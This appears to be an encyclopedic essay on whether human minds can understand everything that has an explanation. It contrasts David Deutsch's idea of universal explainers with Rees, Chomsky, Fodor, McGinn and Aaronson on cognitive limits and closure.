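# Can Humans Understand Anything That Can Be Explained? Universal Explainers and Bounded Minds

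## The question and the ideas it rests on

Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether human beings could, given enough time and help, understand everything that has an explanation. Martin Rees, a British cosmologist who was then president of the Royal Society, doubted it in an interview with Prospect magazine, *Cosmic man* (2010). He said that just as a chimpanzee can't understand quantum theory, there could be "aspects of reality which are beyond the capacity of our brains". He argued that human brains evolved to cope with life on the African savannah some 200,000 years ago, and he saw no particular reason why they should be suited to understanding the deepest levels of physics. He found it remarkable that they get as far as they do.

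Rees guessed in the New Statesman in December 2010 that attempts to understand very complex systems, above all the brain itself, would reach the limits of human understanding before fundamental physics did. In *What are the limits of human understanding*, he wrote of truths that may be too complex for "unaided" human brains, but in the abstract of an Oxford lecture he extended the worry to brains aided by computers. The extended claim is much stronger, since a person with a notebook and a computer can do a great deal that an unaided brain can't.

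David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, holds that any mind able to make conjectures and criticise them can, in principle, understand anything that can be explained. He has quoted Rees's remark to reject it. The linguist Noam Chomsky, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and others hold that the structure of the human mind determines which concepts it can form, so there may be some truths it can never understand.

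Deutsch calls a mind a universal explainer if it can create and understand any explanation that any mind could. The dispute is only about what is explicable, meaning anything with a true explanation that some possible mind could state and understand. If a fact has no explanation, our failure to understand it supports neither side.

### Computational universality

Part of Deutsch's case comes from the theory of computation, in particular from the Turing machine, an imaginary device with very few parts that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machine* describes a version in which a head moves along a tape of squares, each of which holds a 0 or a 1. At any moment the machine is in one of its possible states. A table of instructions lists, for each state and each symbol under the head, what to print, which way to move and which state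 to enter next.

Suppose a machine M has a table of two lines: on a 0, print 1 and move right; on a 1, print 0 and move right. If it starts on the squares 0 1 1, after three steps they read 1 0 0. Another machine, U, has nothing in its own table about flipping digits. Someone writes M's two lines on U's tape, in a code of 0s and 1s, and puts 0 1 1 after them. U reads the first square of M's input and finds a 0. It goes back along the tape to M's line for 0, returns, prints a 1 as that line requires, and marks its place. After two more rounds the input has become 1 0 0. U takes many steps for each of M's, but it reaches the same result. If someone replaces M's two lines with the table of a machine that adds or sorts, U will add or sort.

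A universal Turing machine is one that can do this with the table of any Turing machine. Computational universality is the ability of one machine to carry out any computation that any other machine can, given enough time and memory.

The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that no realistic computer design could compute more than a Turing machine can. According to Harvey Mudd College's *Turing Machines*, it remains a thesis because nobody can prove it without a formal definition of "realistic", but every rival model so far has turned out to be equal to Turing's or weaker. Deutsch goes further and treats universality as a fact about physics. In an essay on artificial intelligence on the Oxford Martin School's website, he argues that a computer could in principle emulate, to any desired precision, everything that the laws of physics require physical objects to do. Brains are physical objects,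 so if he is right, a much larger mind may differ from ours in speed and memory, but we could perform any computation it can, given enough of both.

One of the main disagreements between the two sides is whether equality in computation brings equality in understanding. Rees (2014), in *We'll Never Hit Barriers To Scientific Understanding*, denies that it does. Anyone who has learnt coordinate geometry can picture a circle from its equation, but nobody can picture the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate figure, from the short rule that generates it, even though a computer can easily draw it.

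### Good explanations

In *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory*, Deutsch (2015) takes a scientific explanation to be an account of what exists, how it behaves, and how that behaviour produces what puzzled us. A correct prediction alone doesn't qualify. He considers an explanation good if it is also hard to vary, meaning that it would no longer account for the facts if its details were changed.

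Deutsch illustrated this with the seasons in his 2009 TED talk, *A new way to explain explanation*. In the Greek myth, Hades, god of the underworld, abducts Persephone and binds her to return to him every year. Her mother Demeter's grief causes winter. The myth is testable because it implies that winter comes everywhere at once. This is false, since Australia is warmest when Greece is cold. But a Greek who learned this could easily have changed the story to say that Demeter, when upset, drives the heat away from her and into the other hemisphere. Nothing outside the myth connects its details with the weather, so a storyteller can freely replace them.

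The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis tilts, so each hemisphere leans towards the sun for half of the year. The details matter to this explanation. We know independently that a surface facing away from a source of heat warms less, and that a spinning ball in space keeps pointing the same way. The same tilt also explains why the sun's height in the sky changes. If winter had arrived in both hemispheres at the same time, defenders of the theory could not easily have repaired it.

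Deutsch calls an explanation bad to the extent that it seems not to account for the facts at issue, seems to conflict with explanations that are otherwise good, or could be adapted to fit anything. These judgements depend on what else people know at the time, but truth does not, so a good explanation can be less true than a bad one. A universal explainer may therefore be wrong about many things. Deutsch claims that it can keep finding and correcting its errors without reaching a subject it cannot understand.

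Deutsch acknowledges a gap in this picture. Scientific method, as he describes it, starts from existing conjectures and does not include a way to make new ones. His opponents can accept everything he says about criticism and still ask where the conjectures come from. If a mind could never form the right conjecture, criticising the wrong ones would not produce it.

### Cognitive architecture and conceptual repertoire

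A mind's cognitive architecture is its built-in organisation, which consists of its memory systems, its basic concepts and its ways of forming new ones. It includes working memory, the small store in which a person holds and combines items at one time. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science*, trace two versions of the idea that this architecture limits what people can think. Fodor argued that any finite cognitive system has some "endogenous structure" that constrains which representations it can process, so there are bound to be thoughts that we can't think. His argument would apply equally to a mind with no evolutionary past. Chomsky writes of a "science forming faculty", the set of capacities that people bring to scientific inquiry, which he takes to be a biological endowment with limits like any other.

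Deutsch can agree that minds have an architecture, but he has to deny that the human architecture restricts our concepts in the way Fodor and Chomsky suppose. The machine U had something comparable, a fixed table of instructions, and it could still run the table of any other machine.

The restriction, if there is one, applies to a mind's conceptual repertoire, which means all the concepts it can ever come to have, not just the ones it has now. In his talk, Deutsch pointed out that people had wondered about the stars for about a hundred thousand years without making progress, and that physicists then worked out the source of starlight within forty years of the first clue, radioactivity. They needed the concepts of isotopes, antimatter and nuclear reactions. The earlier stargazers had none of these concepts, but their brains had essentially the same design, so the concept of an isotope was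 in their repertoire even though no one had formed it yet.

What people don't know now is poor evidence of what they could never know. We can't tell a concept nobody has formed yet from one nobody could form, because in both cases we don't know what we are missing. In Confluence's *Black holes are simpler than forests and science has its limits*, Rees raised the possibility that there might be concepts we aren't aware of that are crucial to a full understanding of physical reality.

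### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn gave the pessimistic view its standard vocabulary in 1989. He called a kind of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts could never let it grasp that property or understand that theory. Closure depends on the kind of mind, so dogs can be closed to the properties of electrons even though humans aren't. Something can also be perfectly natural even if humans are closed to it. McGinn thinks the link between brain and consciousness has a scientific explanation that is in itself as ordinary as any other, but that humans can't reach it.

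Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, set three conditions for cognitive closure. First, the obstacle must lie in the mind. We can't observe anything past the edge of the visible universe, but that isn't closure, because no other creature in our position could either. Second, the obstacle must hold in principle. Chomsky separates problems, which we could solve but haven't, from mysteries, which we couldn't, and only mysteries count. Failing to answer a question for lack of money or interest doesn't make it a mystery. Third, the obstacle must be complete, meaning that no true theory of the thing is available to us. A subject can be hard, confusing and unsolved for centuries without meeting these conditions.

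Turing also proved that no machine can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Tamburrini (1998) explains in *Turing machines* that, if Turing was right about what a mechanical procedure is, such results set absolute limits on anything that computes. These limits would apply to a superhuman mind that computes just as they apply to ours, so they are not evidence for or against a limit specific to humans.

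### Representational and imaginative access

McGinn's definition puts grasping a property and understanding a theory side by side, as if they came to much the same thing. Vlerick and Boudry think that this hides an important difference. One relation holds between the world and our theories of it. People have representational access to some part of the world if they can produce a correct theory of it, whether or not the theory makes intuitive sense to them. The other relation holds between a theory and the minds of the people who have it. They have imaginative access if they can grasp the correct theory intuitively, beyond manipulating its symbols. (In 2017 Vlerick and Boudry called a failure of this intuitive kind "psychological closure". With the physicist Taner Edis they renamed it "imaginative closure" in 2020, because they had come to find the older adjective too broad.)

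In Einstein's theory of gravity, a massive object curves the four-dimensional combination of space and time around it. Physicists have representational access to this curvature, since the GPS receiver in a phone relies on the theory to get its position right. But as Boudry and colleagues observe, physicists can't picture a four-dimensional continuum bending around a star as effortlessly as they picture an apple falling from a tree.

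It is also common to understand a theory that is wrong. A student can fully and comfortably grasp Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the Earth is at rest in the middle. So neither a feeling of understanding nor bewilderment proves whether we have access to the world. Vlerick and Boudry use this against McGinn, whose evidence for closure is largely how baffled we feel when we think about consciousness. Imaginative access also seems to change over time. Vlerick and Boudry cite the philosopher Robert McCauley, who points out that a moving Earth, deadly microbes and solid objects made mostly of empty space once seemed as contrary to common sense as quantum mechanics does today.

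### Four things that "understand" can mean

The word "understand" covers at least four achievements, which general relativity can illustrate. Einstein discovered the theory without being taught it. A good physics student can follow it once a teacher has explained it, though hardly any student would have come up with it. An astronomer can check it by comparing a star's position in a photograph of an eclipse with the position calculated from the theory, and so could a careful assistant who couldn't reconstruct the theory's reasoning. An engineer can use it by typing the right correction into a satellite's software without grasping why the correction has the form it does.

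A person may be able to do one of these and not another. Vlerick and Boudry describe a scientist who has no intuitive grasp of a theory but judges it correct because she knows it came from thorough inquiry and testing. They also consider a theory that we could not grasp even if someone presented it to us by magic. This would be a failure to follow the theory, which goes well beyond a failure to discover it. They give quantum mechanics as an example of using a theory without grasping it. A physicist can apply Schrödinger's equation and describe the behaviour of particles accurately while finding it senseless that a particle should be in two places at once.

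Computers make this last case more pressing. Rees imagines a machine that runs through millions of possible materials and finds the recipe for a superconductor that works at room temperature, carrying electricity without resistance. Engineers could test the recipe and build power lines with it even if nobody could say why it worked. By Deutsch's standard, they would have a useful fact but no explanation.

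The two sides sometimes address different questions, because discovering an explanation is different from understanding one. A universal explainer must be able to create explanations as well as follow them, so Deutsch is committed to a claim about discovery. Chomsky's mysteries also mainly concern discovery, since they are questions whose answers human science could never reach. Rees worries mostly about understanding, and he readily accepts that machines may discover, and people may use, much that no human understands. Even if people would never have discovered a theory by themselves, they might still be able to learn it from someone who already had it.

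## The case that people can understand anything explicable

Deutsch made his case at length in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). The case needs an account of where new ideas come from.

### How people create knowledge

In an August 2011 radio interview, Deutsch called it "completely untrue" that experience implants true ideas about the world in our minds (transcribed in Jordan (2012), *2011-08-29 David Deutsch radio interview on KERA's "Think" with Krys Boyd (transcript)*).

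Through an ordinary telescope, a quasar looks like a faint star. Astronomers explain its light by matter falling into a huge black hole at the centre of a distant galaxy. Nobody could find the black hole just by looking harder at that point of light, so someone had to guess that it was there. Observations then let astronomers rule out other guesses, such as the idea that quasars were odd stars in our own galaxy. Deutsch writes, as quoted in Eliason's notes on *The Beginning of Infinity*, that the main use of experience is "to choose between theories that have already been guessed".

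The explanation was not in anyone's genes either, though genes can hold a great deal of knowledge. Deutsch told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*, that a wolf chasing a rabbit through a forest can handle a pattern of trees it has never seen because it inherited a program more sophisticated than anything in robotics. But he explained in an interview with Nautilus that life without explanations can only have knowledge of things that affected whether some gene spread, and knowing about quasars has never helped a wolf leave more cubs.

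Deutsch, following the philosopher Karl Popper, thinks that people make progress by conjecture and criticism. They guess at what might be true, look for faults in the guess, and replace it with a better one. The reviewer at Fourmilab describes this as evolution inside the mind, with conjectures as the mutations and criticism as the selection. But when the investor Naval (2024), in *The Deutsch Files III*, asked whether human thought was simply a faster search, Deutsch answered that it could also leap over gaps that evolution can't. Evolution could turn a limb into a pterodactyl's wing only if every animal along the way could survive. It could never produce a defence against asteroids, because a dangerous one strikes only once in a few million years and nothing selects for a defence in between. An aeronautical engineer can propose in one sentence that a plane's tail should be a single piece.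 If she had to reach that design through tiny changes and build a plane for each one, most of the planes would probably never fly.

Naval also raised a popular alternative, that creativity is just mixing old ideas together. Deutsch objected only to the word "just". If creativity were only mixing, he replied, a skyscraper would contain nothing that wasn't already there when our ancestors were banging rocks together. This reply is weaker than it looks, because a small stock of old parts can yield things that are new by any ordinary standard. Twenty-six letters, for example, are enough for every book in English. An opponent can accept that the skyscraper is new and still hold that the stock determines what people can make from it.

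Deutsch gives the same account of learning. In Sana's *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview from September 2025, he rejected what Popper called the bucket theory of the mind, in which a teacher pours knowledge into a pupil. He said the pupil has to guess what the teacher means, using the teacher's words and behaviour as clues. If Deutsch is right, following an explanation takes conjecture, just as discovering one does, although the pupil has far better clues. So a mind that could never form the right conjecture, even with the best teaching, could neither discover the theory nor understand it.

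### The jump to universality

None of this rules out a limit on which guesses a mind can make. Deutsch thinks human minds have no such limit, partly because other systems have become universal in their own fields. Often someone had been improving such a system bit by bit, and then one more change let it do everything in its field. He calls this a "jump to universality".

Numerals are a good example. A Roman clerk whose largest sign is M, for a thousand, needs a thousand Ms to write a million. He can invent a sign for a million, but he would need a thousand of those to write a billion, unless he invented yet another sign. Indian mathematicians changed the rules instead. They used ten digits, including a zero, and let a digit's place fix its value, so that a 7 can mean seven or seven thousand. A million is then seven digits long and a billion is ten, and the same ten digits can write any whole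 number.

Writing made a similar jump. In a script with one sign for each word, a scribe can't write a new word until somebody invents a sign for it. Letters stand for sounds, so a printer in 1600 could already have printed "isotope", three centuries before anyone needed the word. The people who first used letters need not have intended this. A scribe who adopted letters only to spell foreign names could have used them to spell every other word too.

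No system can do more than a universal one, at least within its field. Once a set of numerals can express every whole number, another set can improve on it only by being shorter or easier to calculate with. The same holds for computers. According to Times Higher Education's review of *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch places their jump to universality in the work of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing in the 1930s, after hints from Charles Babbage and Ada Lovelace a century earlier.

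Deutsch thinks that human minds have made this kind of jump with explanations, and that this is why there is no higher level for a cleverer species to reach. Other animals have not made the jump. They have "limited repertoires", according to The Independent's review, *The Beginning of Infinity*, and only a rare mutation can extend them. When Naval suggested that people could connect any idea with any other because they are universal, Deutsch agreed that this was what "universal" meant, saying, "We can get to any idea."

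Deutsch conjectures that evolution could have produced this ability without selecting for it directly. An ape can copy a simple movement, but it fails once the action has a complicated purpose. Early humans could guess what an action was for, so they picked up far more of their group's know-how. Deutsch argued in the Sana interview that creativity evolved for this kind of learning, and that for hundreds of thousands of years people very rarely used it for anything else, such as wondering whether there was a better way to make a campfire. He called the idea "rather heterodox" and offered little evidence for it, but it does explain how an ability could reach far beyond what it evolved to do.

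The decimal digits in Deutsch's comparison are universal only for numbers. We can show that they represent every whole number because we know what a whole number is, but no one has a comparable account of what all the possible explanations are. Deutsch accepts something close to this. He told Naval that it is "inherently impossible" to prove anything about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a program with the full range of human thought, while we have no theory of it. If so, it is equally impossible to prove that human minds can reach every explanation, and the claim that they can is a conjecture. Deutsch doesn't regard this as a defect, since he thinks all knowledge is conjectural, even in mathematics, but it is a reason to be careful about calling the alternatives impossible.

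One alternative is a limited explainer, a mind that can explain some things and not others. Patel suggested that a cat might be one. A cat may climb onto a kitchen counter and jump on a door handle to open the door, without having seen any other cat do it. This looks like a small conjecture followed by a test. Deutsch replied that an inherited program for jumping on branches could produce the same behaviour in a kitchen. He added that a dog stuck in a bush can only shake itself, because it has no concept of making things worse for a moment to get free. He may well be right that cats and dogs aren't explainers, but these two examples don't show that no mind could be a limited explainer.

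Patel also pressed Deutsch on differences among people. Patel said that 21 to 24 per cent of Americans score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where people can't, for example, find the expiry date on a driving licence. He asked whether they could learn the theory of quantum computing, and Deutsch said yes. Leaving aside brain damage, Deutsch thinks they are like someone from a culture that doesn't reason in terms of logic, who would have a lot to learn first and would have to want to learn it. Patel answered that identical twins who grow up in different families get very similar IQ scores, with a correlation of 0.8. Deutsch suggested that some trait nobody has identified might lead parents to treat such twins alike. By his own standard this is a poor explanation, because an unidentified trait could account for almost any result. He doesn't need it, though, because inherited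 differences in speed and memory would fit the twin data just as well, and every healthy person could still understand the same range of things.

In the book, he was tentative about machines. "My guess is that every AI is a person," he wrote in chapter 7. By "AI" he meant what he now calls AGI, and by "person" he meant a general-purpose explainer. He thought there could conceivably be other levels of universality between an AI and a general-purpose explainer. Creativity, consciousness and some related attributes seemed to him to have arrived in humans in one jump, and he tentatively assumed that none of them could exist without the others.

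He has since become firmer about the first of these but not the second. Deutsch and Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* lists "AGIs are people" among the points of a talk he gave, without calling it a guess, and he told Sana the same in 2025. But when the Sana interviewers asked whether a theory of AGI would also explain consciousness, he said "I can't tell", though he would be very surprised if the two were independent. In a December 2025 interview, The Spectator's *David Deutsch*, he said that the AI community was nowhere near achieving AGI and that large language models were not the way to it. He does accept that a machine could persuade him. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that he agreed to a test from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in which a future model would solve quantum gravity and explain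 why it chose that problem and how it found the answer.

### The reply to Rees

In Chapter 3 of the book, Deutsch answers Rees, who had compared us to a chimpanzee faced with quantum theory. Deutsch wrote that this "cannot be so". His argument has three premises.

1. If some part of reality is beyond the capacity of our brains, then either we lack speed and memory or we are unable to think in the right kind of way.
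2. If we lack speed and memory, we can make up for it with computers, as we have for centuries with pencil and paper.
3. If we are unable to think in the right kind of way, and no amount of automation would help, then that part of reality is not explicable, and believing in it is like believing in the supernatural.

So nothing explicable is beyond us.

The first premise rests on computational universality, which Deutsch told Patel means that our hardware is limited only in speed and memory. He often illustrates the second premise with a remark attributed to Einstein, "My pencil and I are more clever than I," though he admitted in 2025 that he didn't know its source. How much the second premise can support depends on how far "in principle" lets us ignore the limits of human lifespans and the supply of paper.

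In Patel's interview, Deutsch also gives an answer that doesn't involve the supernatural to the worry about kinds of thinking. Suppose that extraterrestrials have a piece of brain for forming some concept, and we don't. Deutsch points out that a piece of brain affects the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals. He argues that an artificial device could work out which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust, so with one attached, we could form the concept too. He makes the same argument about a person born without the hardware needed for love. If the argument works, an implant could remove a limit on the kinds of thinking we can do. But "we" then includes people with new brain parts. Somebody who doubts that a human being could understand the extraterrestrials' theory may reply that needing such parts is just what she meant.

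### Does "inexplicable to us" mean "inexplicable"?

In the book, though, Deutsch relies on premise 3, writing that an inability of this kind would be "just another claim that the world is not explicable". This seems mistaken. If a much larger mind had a true theory that no human could ever understand, its subject would be inexplicable to us but still explicable, because that mind had explained it. Similarly, chimpanzees cannot understand quantum theory, but no one concludes from this that atoms are supernatural.

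Deutsch answers that a chimpanzee is not an explainer at all, so we can't infer anything about the gap between two explainers from the gap between a chimpanzee and a physicist. This is a fair objection to Rees's comparison, but it doesn't establish premise 3, which assumes that all explainers can explain the same things. If they can, then whatever humans could never explain, nobody could, and the premise follows at once. But someone who doubts this has no reason to accept the premise, so as a step in a proof it begs the question.

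He probably doesn't mean it as a proof. He told Patel that his view is a philosophical theory, which no experiment could refute, and that his case for it is that every proposed limit turns out to be a bad explanation. No one has said what kind of explanation only superhumans could understand. Until someone does, people can put whatever they like in the realm beyond human understanding, which he compares in the book to the realm of Persephone and her fellow deities. He gave Patel the sillier example of a theory that a humanoid robot had replaced Patel a minute ago and would recite a prepared script for the next few minutes. Nobody could rule that out on the spot either, but that isn't a reason to believe it.

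Deutsch contrasted such ideas with a limit he does accept, which is that most mathematical propositions are undecidable. He said we know this because mathematicians produced an argument whose steps make sense, not because someone remarked that it would be arrogant to think we could decide everything. Once we have such an argument, we can also ask what it implies. If the laws of physics contained an undecidable function, our predictions would be worse, but we could still write the function down, study its properties and understand the laws.

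His demand for an explanation of the limit is reasonable if he wants a description of the obstacle in us, but unfair if he wants a description of the superhuman explanation itself. We would expect to be unable to describe such an explanation if it existed, so our failure to describe one is no evidence that none exists. But we might be able to describe the obstacle. Turing showed that there are things no machine can compute, and he didn't have to compute them to do it. Similarly, someone could find a feature of the human mind that keeps it from forming certain concepts, even if she couldn't form those concepts herself.

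The journalist John Horgan raised an obstacle of this sort in *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, his response to the book in Scientific American. He argued that Rees's view is more scientific, because we know from science that natural selection designed us for reproducing and "not for understanding black holes or protein-folding". This is enough to defeat the comparison with the supernatural, since a brain with limits is as natural as an eye that can't see ultraviolet. But it is weak evidence that such a limit exists. The brain evolved to meet our ancestors' needs, yet people have since developed good theories of both of Horgan's examples.

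Horgan also thinks physics is already running into our cognitive limits. He wrote that most physicists accept quantum mechanics because it works, not because it makes sense. Deutsch thinks it makes perfect sense if we accept that there are many universes, and Horgan asks whether an explanation that hardly anyone else finds compelling is really an explanation. By Deutsch's criteria it can be, because an account can be hard to vary even if few people find it compelling. And a physicist who finds a correct theory senseless may lack only imaginative access to it.

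Deutsch shifts the burden of proof, and against some opponents he is right to. A philosopher who claims that we could never understand consciousness should explain what would stop us. But Rees said only that there *could be* aspects of reality beyond us, and the lack of a good argument for a limit doesn't show that there is none. Deutsch also has something to explain, since he says that nobody yet understands the program that makes us creative. His reply supports the view that we have no good reason yet to believe in any particular limit of kind, but not his much stronger claim that "That cannot be so."

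He held this view just as strongly in the Sana interview, fourteen years after the book. He said that believing in realms that would remain inaccessible to us, however much knowledge we gained, is no different from believing that humans can't reach the top of Mount Olympus because supernatural people live there. He added that the things we can't reach at present are "crude and simple". The sun is far more massive than we are, but we can say very accurately what it will be doing a billion years from now. This is a good answer to people who find humans insignificant next to the stars, but the sun's simplicity has no bearing on Rees's worry about truths that are too complicated for us.

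### Aaronson's ceiling

Three years before Deutsch's book, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued more directly that there is no level of understanding above ours. *The Singularity Is Far* (Aaronson, 2008) argues against the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected advances in AI and other technologies to let people transcend biology by about 2045. Aaronson thought most of Kurzweil's predictions were possible, but that Kurzweil expected them far too soon. The one idea he had real trouble with was that future AIs would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs.

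He compared it with the natural but mistaken guess that some machines are as far beyond Turing machines as Turing machines are beyond finite automata. Finite automata, the weakest machines in the standard theory, have a fixed number of internal states and no tape to write on. To check whether every opening bracket in a line has its closing bracket, a machine must keep track of how many brackets are still open. A finite automaton with ten states can distinguish at most ten counts, and one with a hundred states also fails, just at a higher count. A Turing machine can write the count on its tape, so it can handle any line. But in Aaronson's words, "There is a ceiling to computational expressive power," and machines that reach it, as Turing machines do, differ only in speed.

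If minds are like this, a superior mind would be a faster one. Aaronson imagined a human who thought ten thousand times faster than we do. We would need about 27 years to follow one day of that person's thinking, but we could follow it, and so we could understand the history that such minds made by playing it "in extreme slow motion". He later proposed, as what he called a strong guess, that for every AI that can physically exist there is some number *k* such that a reasonably intelligent human could understand the AI perfectly well if it ran *k* times slower. He suggested that *k* might be around 10<sup>20</sup>, at which one second of the AI's thought would last about three trillion years.

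Aaronson noted then that Deutsch argues for the same conclusion, but his own argument is better supported than premise 3. He has a reason from the theory of computation for thinking that the ladder ends, so he doesn't have to accuse anyone of believing in the supernatural. The weak point is the move from machines to minds, where he has to assume that a person who can follow each step of a computation can come to understand what it is about. He also claims less than Deutsch does, because a person could follow a faster mind's ideas in slow motion without being able to discover any of them.

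Aaronson's later writing allows for minds much better than ours. Debating the psychologist Steven Pinker in July 2022 (*More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*), he described a superintelligence as something that would exceed the mathematician John von Neumann as much as von Neumann exceeded an average person, in understanding and insight and not just in memory or calculation speed. He saw no reason to think that the human brain is near the physical limits, because the width of the birth canal and the brain's need for energy restricted its size, and evolution never optimised it for algebraic number theory. Such a superintelligence is compatible with the ceiling, because two machines can have the same expressive power while one runs a vastly better program, and an average person can learn to follow a proof of von Neumann's that she would never have found. But it does mean that a superior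 mind might be more than "merely faster" than ours.

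## The case that our cognitive architecture fixes what we can think

Deutsch asks anyone who believes in a limit to say what would cause it. Chomsky and Fodor both point to the mind's built-in structure. They think a mind needs this structure to learn anything at all, and that the same structure puts some thoughts out of its reach.

The weak version of this claim is that there are thoughts no human can have. The strong version adds that some of these thoughts are true explanations of things that matter, and that we have no other way to understand those things. The strong version would refute Deutsch, but he could accept the weak one, because a thought we can't have might be only an odd way of putting something we can already say.

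### Scope and limits

People often call Chomsky a "mysterian", a name that comes from the philosopher Owen Flanagan's label for the view that science may never completely explain consciousness. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, a lecture he gave at the Vatican, Chomsky (2014) answers that "truism" would be a better name for his view. Human genes let an embryo grow arms, legs and mammalian eyes, and for the same reason they prevent it from growing wings or insect eyes. An embryo whose genes imposed no constraints would turn into a shapeless blob, moulded by the accidents of its surroundings. Chomsky expects minds to be like bodies in this respect. He thinks a mind without limits would have no abilities either, so we should be grateful for our mysteries.

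In *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension*, Chomsky and Moro discuss such a limit in rats. A rat can learn to run quite complicated mazes. But suppose the rule is to turn right at every prime-numbered junction (the second, third, fifth, seventh and so on) and left at the others. A rat might memorise a short maze of this kind, but it would be lost if someone added more junctions. Chomsky says that no training would help, because the rat doesn't have the concept of a prime number and can't be given it. He asks, "Why shouldn't it be true of us?" Elsewhere he adds that mysteries are relative to a species. Ants and bees navigate by instinct in ways that are beyond our unaided minds, though instruments sometimes let us match them.

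The rat is a better example than Rees's chimpanzee, because Chomsky can name the missing concept. It also shows that some minds can have a limit of the strong kind, since there are important truths about prime numbers that a rat has no way to grasp without that concept. But Deutsch's answer to the chimpanzee example applies here too. A rat isn't an explainer, so its limits may not be evidence of ours.

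Chomsky expects limits even in a mind that can explain things, because people learn a great deal from little evidence. In *What kind of creatures are we*, he gives the example "instinctively, eagles that fly swim", which means that the eagles swim by instinct, not that they fly by instinct, although "fly" is the nearer verb. A child could have guessed that an adverb goes with the nearest verb. Chomsky argues that nothing the child hears would be enough to rule out this guess, so the child's genetic endowment must have done so beforehand.

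Chomsky thinks science works in a similar way. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce held that people can hit on correct theories only because their minds supply a narrow range of "admissible hypotheses". Chomsky adds that a mind that supplies some hypotheses and questions must exclude others. A different mind might see that the right question to ask is one we can't formulate.

A small example shows why a learner needs some restriction. Suppose that each card in a pack is red or blue, square or round, large or small, and with or without a border, which makes 16 kinds of card. A teacher has chosen a rule for which kinds are "zibs", out of 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, possible rules. An open-minded learner is told whether each of ten kinds is a zib, and regards every rule that fits as equally likely. Six kinds remain, so 2<sup>6</sup>, or 64, rules still fit. For any one of the six,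 32 of these rules make it a zib and 32 don't, so the ten examples don't help the learner predict whether it is one.

A strict learner trying to work out which cards are "zibs" considers only rules about a single feature, such as "zibs are red". He starts with eight possible rules and can find the right one from three well-chosen cards, but he can never learn that zibs are the cards that are both red and square. This is a small example of Chomsky's trade-off, since the restriction that lets him learn quickly also keeps him from learning some rules.

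A more flexible learner tries the rules about single features first. When the cards refute all of these, she moves on to rules about two features, and then to more complicated ones. She finds the simple rules as fast as the strict learner does, and she can still reach any rule about the four features. So to learn fast, a mind must favour some hypotheses over others, but it needn't exclude any. Chomsky leaves some room for this when he writes that certain ideas may be inaccessible to us altogether, or merely "too remote in some accessibility hierarchy" for us to reach in fact. How much he concedes to Deutsch here depends on how much time the learner has.

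The comparison with language also supports less than it seems to, because a limit on what we absorb without effort need not limit what we can understand. If extraterrestrials did attach their adverbs to the nearest verb, human children might be unable to pick up the language as they pick up English. In *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, Vlerick (2014) writes that, on Chomsky's theory, we couldn't acquire such a language, "at least not in the way young children" acquire their first. An adult could still read the rule in a grammar book and apply it.

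Chomsky suspects that people resist his truism because they treat minds differently from other organs, and he mentions Deutsch's book as a recent example. The gut has its own nervous system, with 100 million nerve cells in the small intestine alone, and everyone accepts that its structure determines what it can and can't do. Chomsky sees no reason to study the brain any differently. But something with a fixed structure can also have a very wide range, as a universal Turing machine does. The two sides disagree about whether the brain's range is more like the gut's or the universal machine's.

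Chomsky also argues from history that we have already met a limit. Galileo and his successors thought they understood something if a skilled craftsman could in principle build a machine that did the same thing, with parts that acted on one another by contact. Newton's gravity didn't meet this standard, because the sun pulls on the Earth across empty space. Newton himself called this "so great an Absurdity" that no competent thinker could ever believe it, and he spent the rest of his life looking for a way round it. Later physicists got used to it. In Chomsky's view, they gave up hope that the world itself would be intelligible and settled for intelligible theories about it.

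This was an important change in what scientists asked for, but they still reached a theory. Newton's readers could follow his laws and use them to calculate a planet's path, so they had representational access to gravity and lacked only imaginative access. Boudry and colleagues complain that Chomsky wavers between the two in his account of mysteries. The mystery also didn't last in its original form. In Einstein's theory, changes in the curvature of space-time spread no faster than light, so nothing acts at a distance. Chomsky could reply that no craftsman can build a curved space-time either. But this makes intelligibility depend on Galileo's seventeenth-century standard, and it isn't clear why a theory that fails to meet it should count as one we don't understand.

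Chomsky is more cautious about present-day mysteries than the word "truism" suggests. He says only that they "could be" permanent. One of his candidates is voluntary action, for which he cites the neuroscientists Emilio Bizzi and Robert Ajemian. They wrote that movement researchers are coming to understand the puppet and its strings but know nothing about the puppeteer.

### No mind without structure

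Fodor's version of the argument doesn't depend on biology. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, he took thinking to be computation on mental representations, which are structured much like sentences. So he agreed with Deutsch that minds compute, but still concluded that every mind has limits.

Vlerick quotes the argument from Fodor's 1983 book, which uses a brick as an example. A brick has no structure of the relevant kind, and it has no beliefs and learns nothing. Anything that learns must have some structure of its own, and Fodor found it "hard to see how" a theory could attribute such structure to a mind without implying some constraints on what it can believe. Vlerick sets out the reasoning in steps, roughly as follows.

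1. Human minds have built-in structure.
2. A mind with built-in structure can form only some of the representations that are theoretically possible.
3. A mind with this restriction must miss some true and significant beliefs about the world.
4. So there are true and significant beliefs that human minds can't form.

Boudry and colleagues report that Fodor dismissed the idea of an unbounded mind as "just incoherent". He seems to have thought that only a mind with no structure could be free of all restrictions, and that a thing with no structure wouldn't be a mind.

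The first two steps establish only the weak claim. Fodor needs step 3 to reach the strong one, but Vlerick rejects step 3 because a mind that lacks one way of representing a thing can still represent it in another. He imagines two creatures that can locate points in space. The first uses coordinates, such as 3 across and 5 up. The second divides the space into smaller and smaller frames and picks out the tiny frame that contains the point. It may be unable to think in coordinates, but it can locate every point just as precisely. Similarly, a bat finds a fly by its echo, while a frog finds it by sight.

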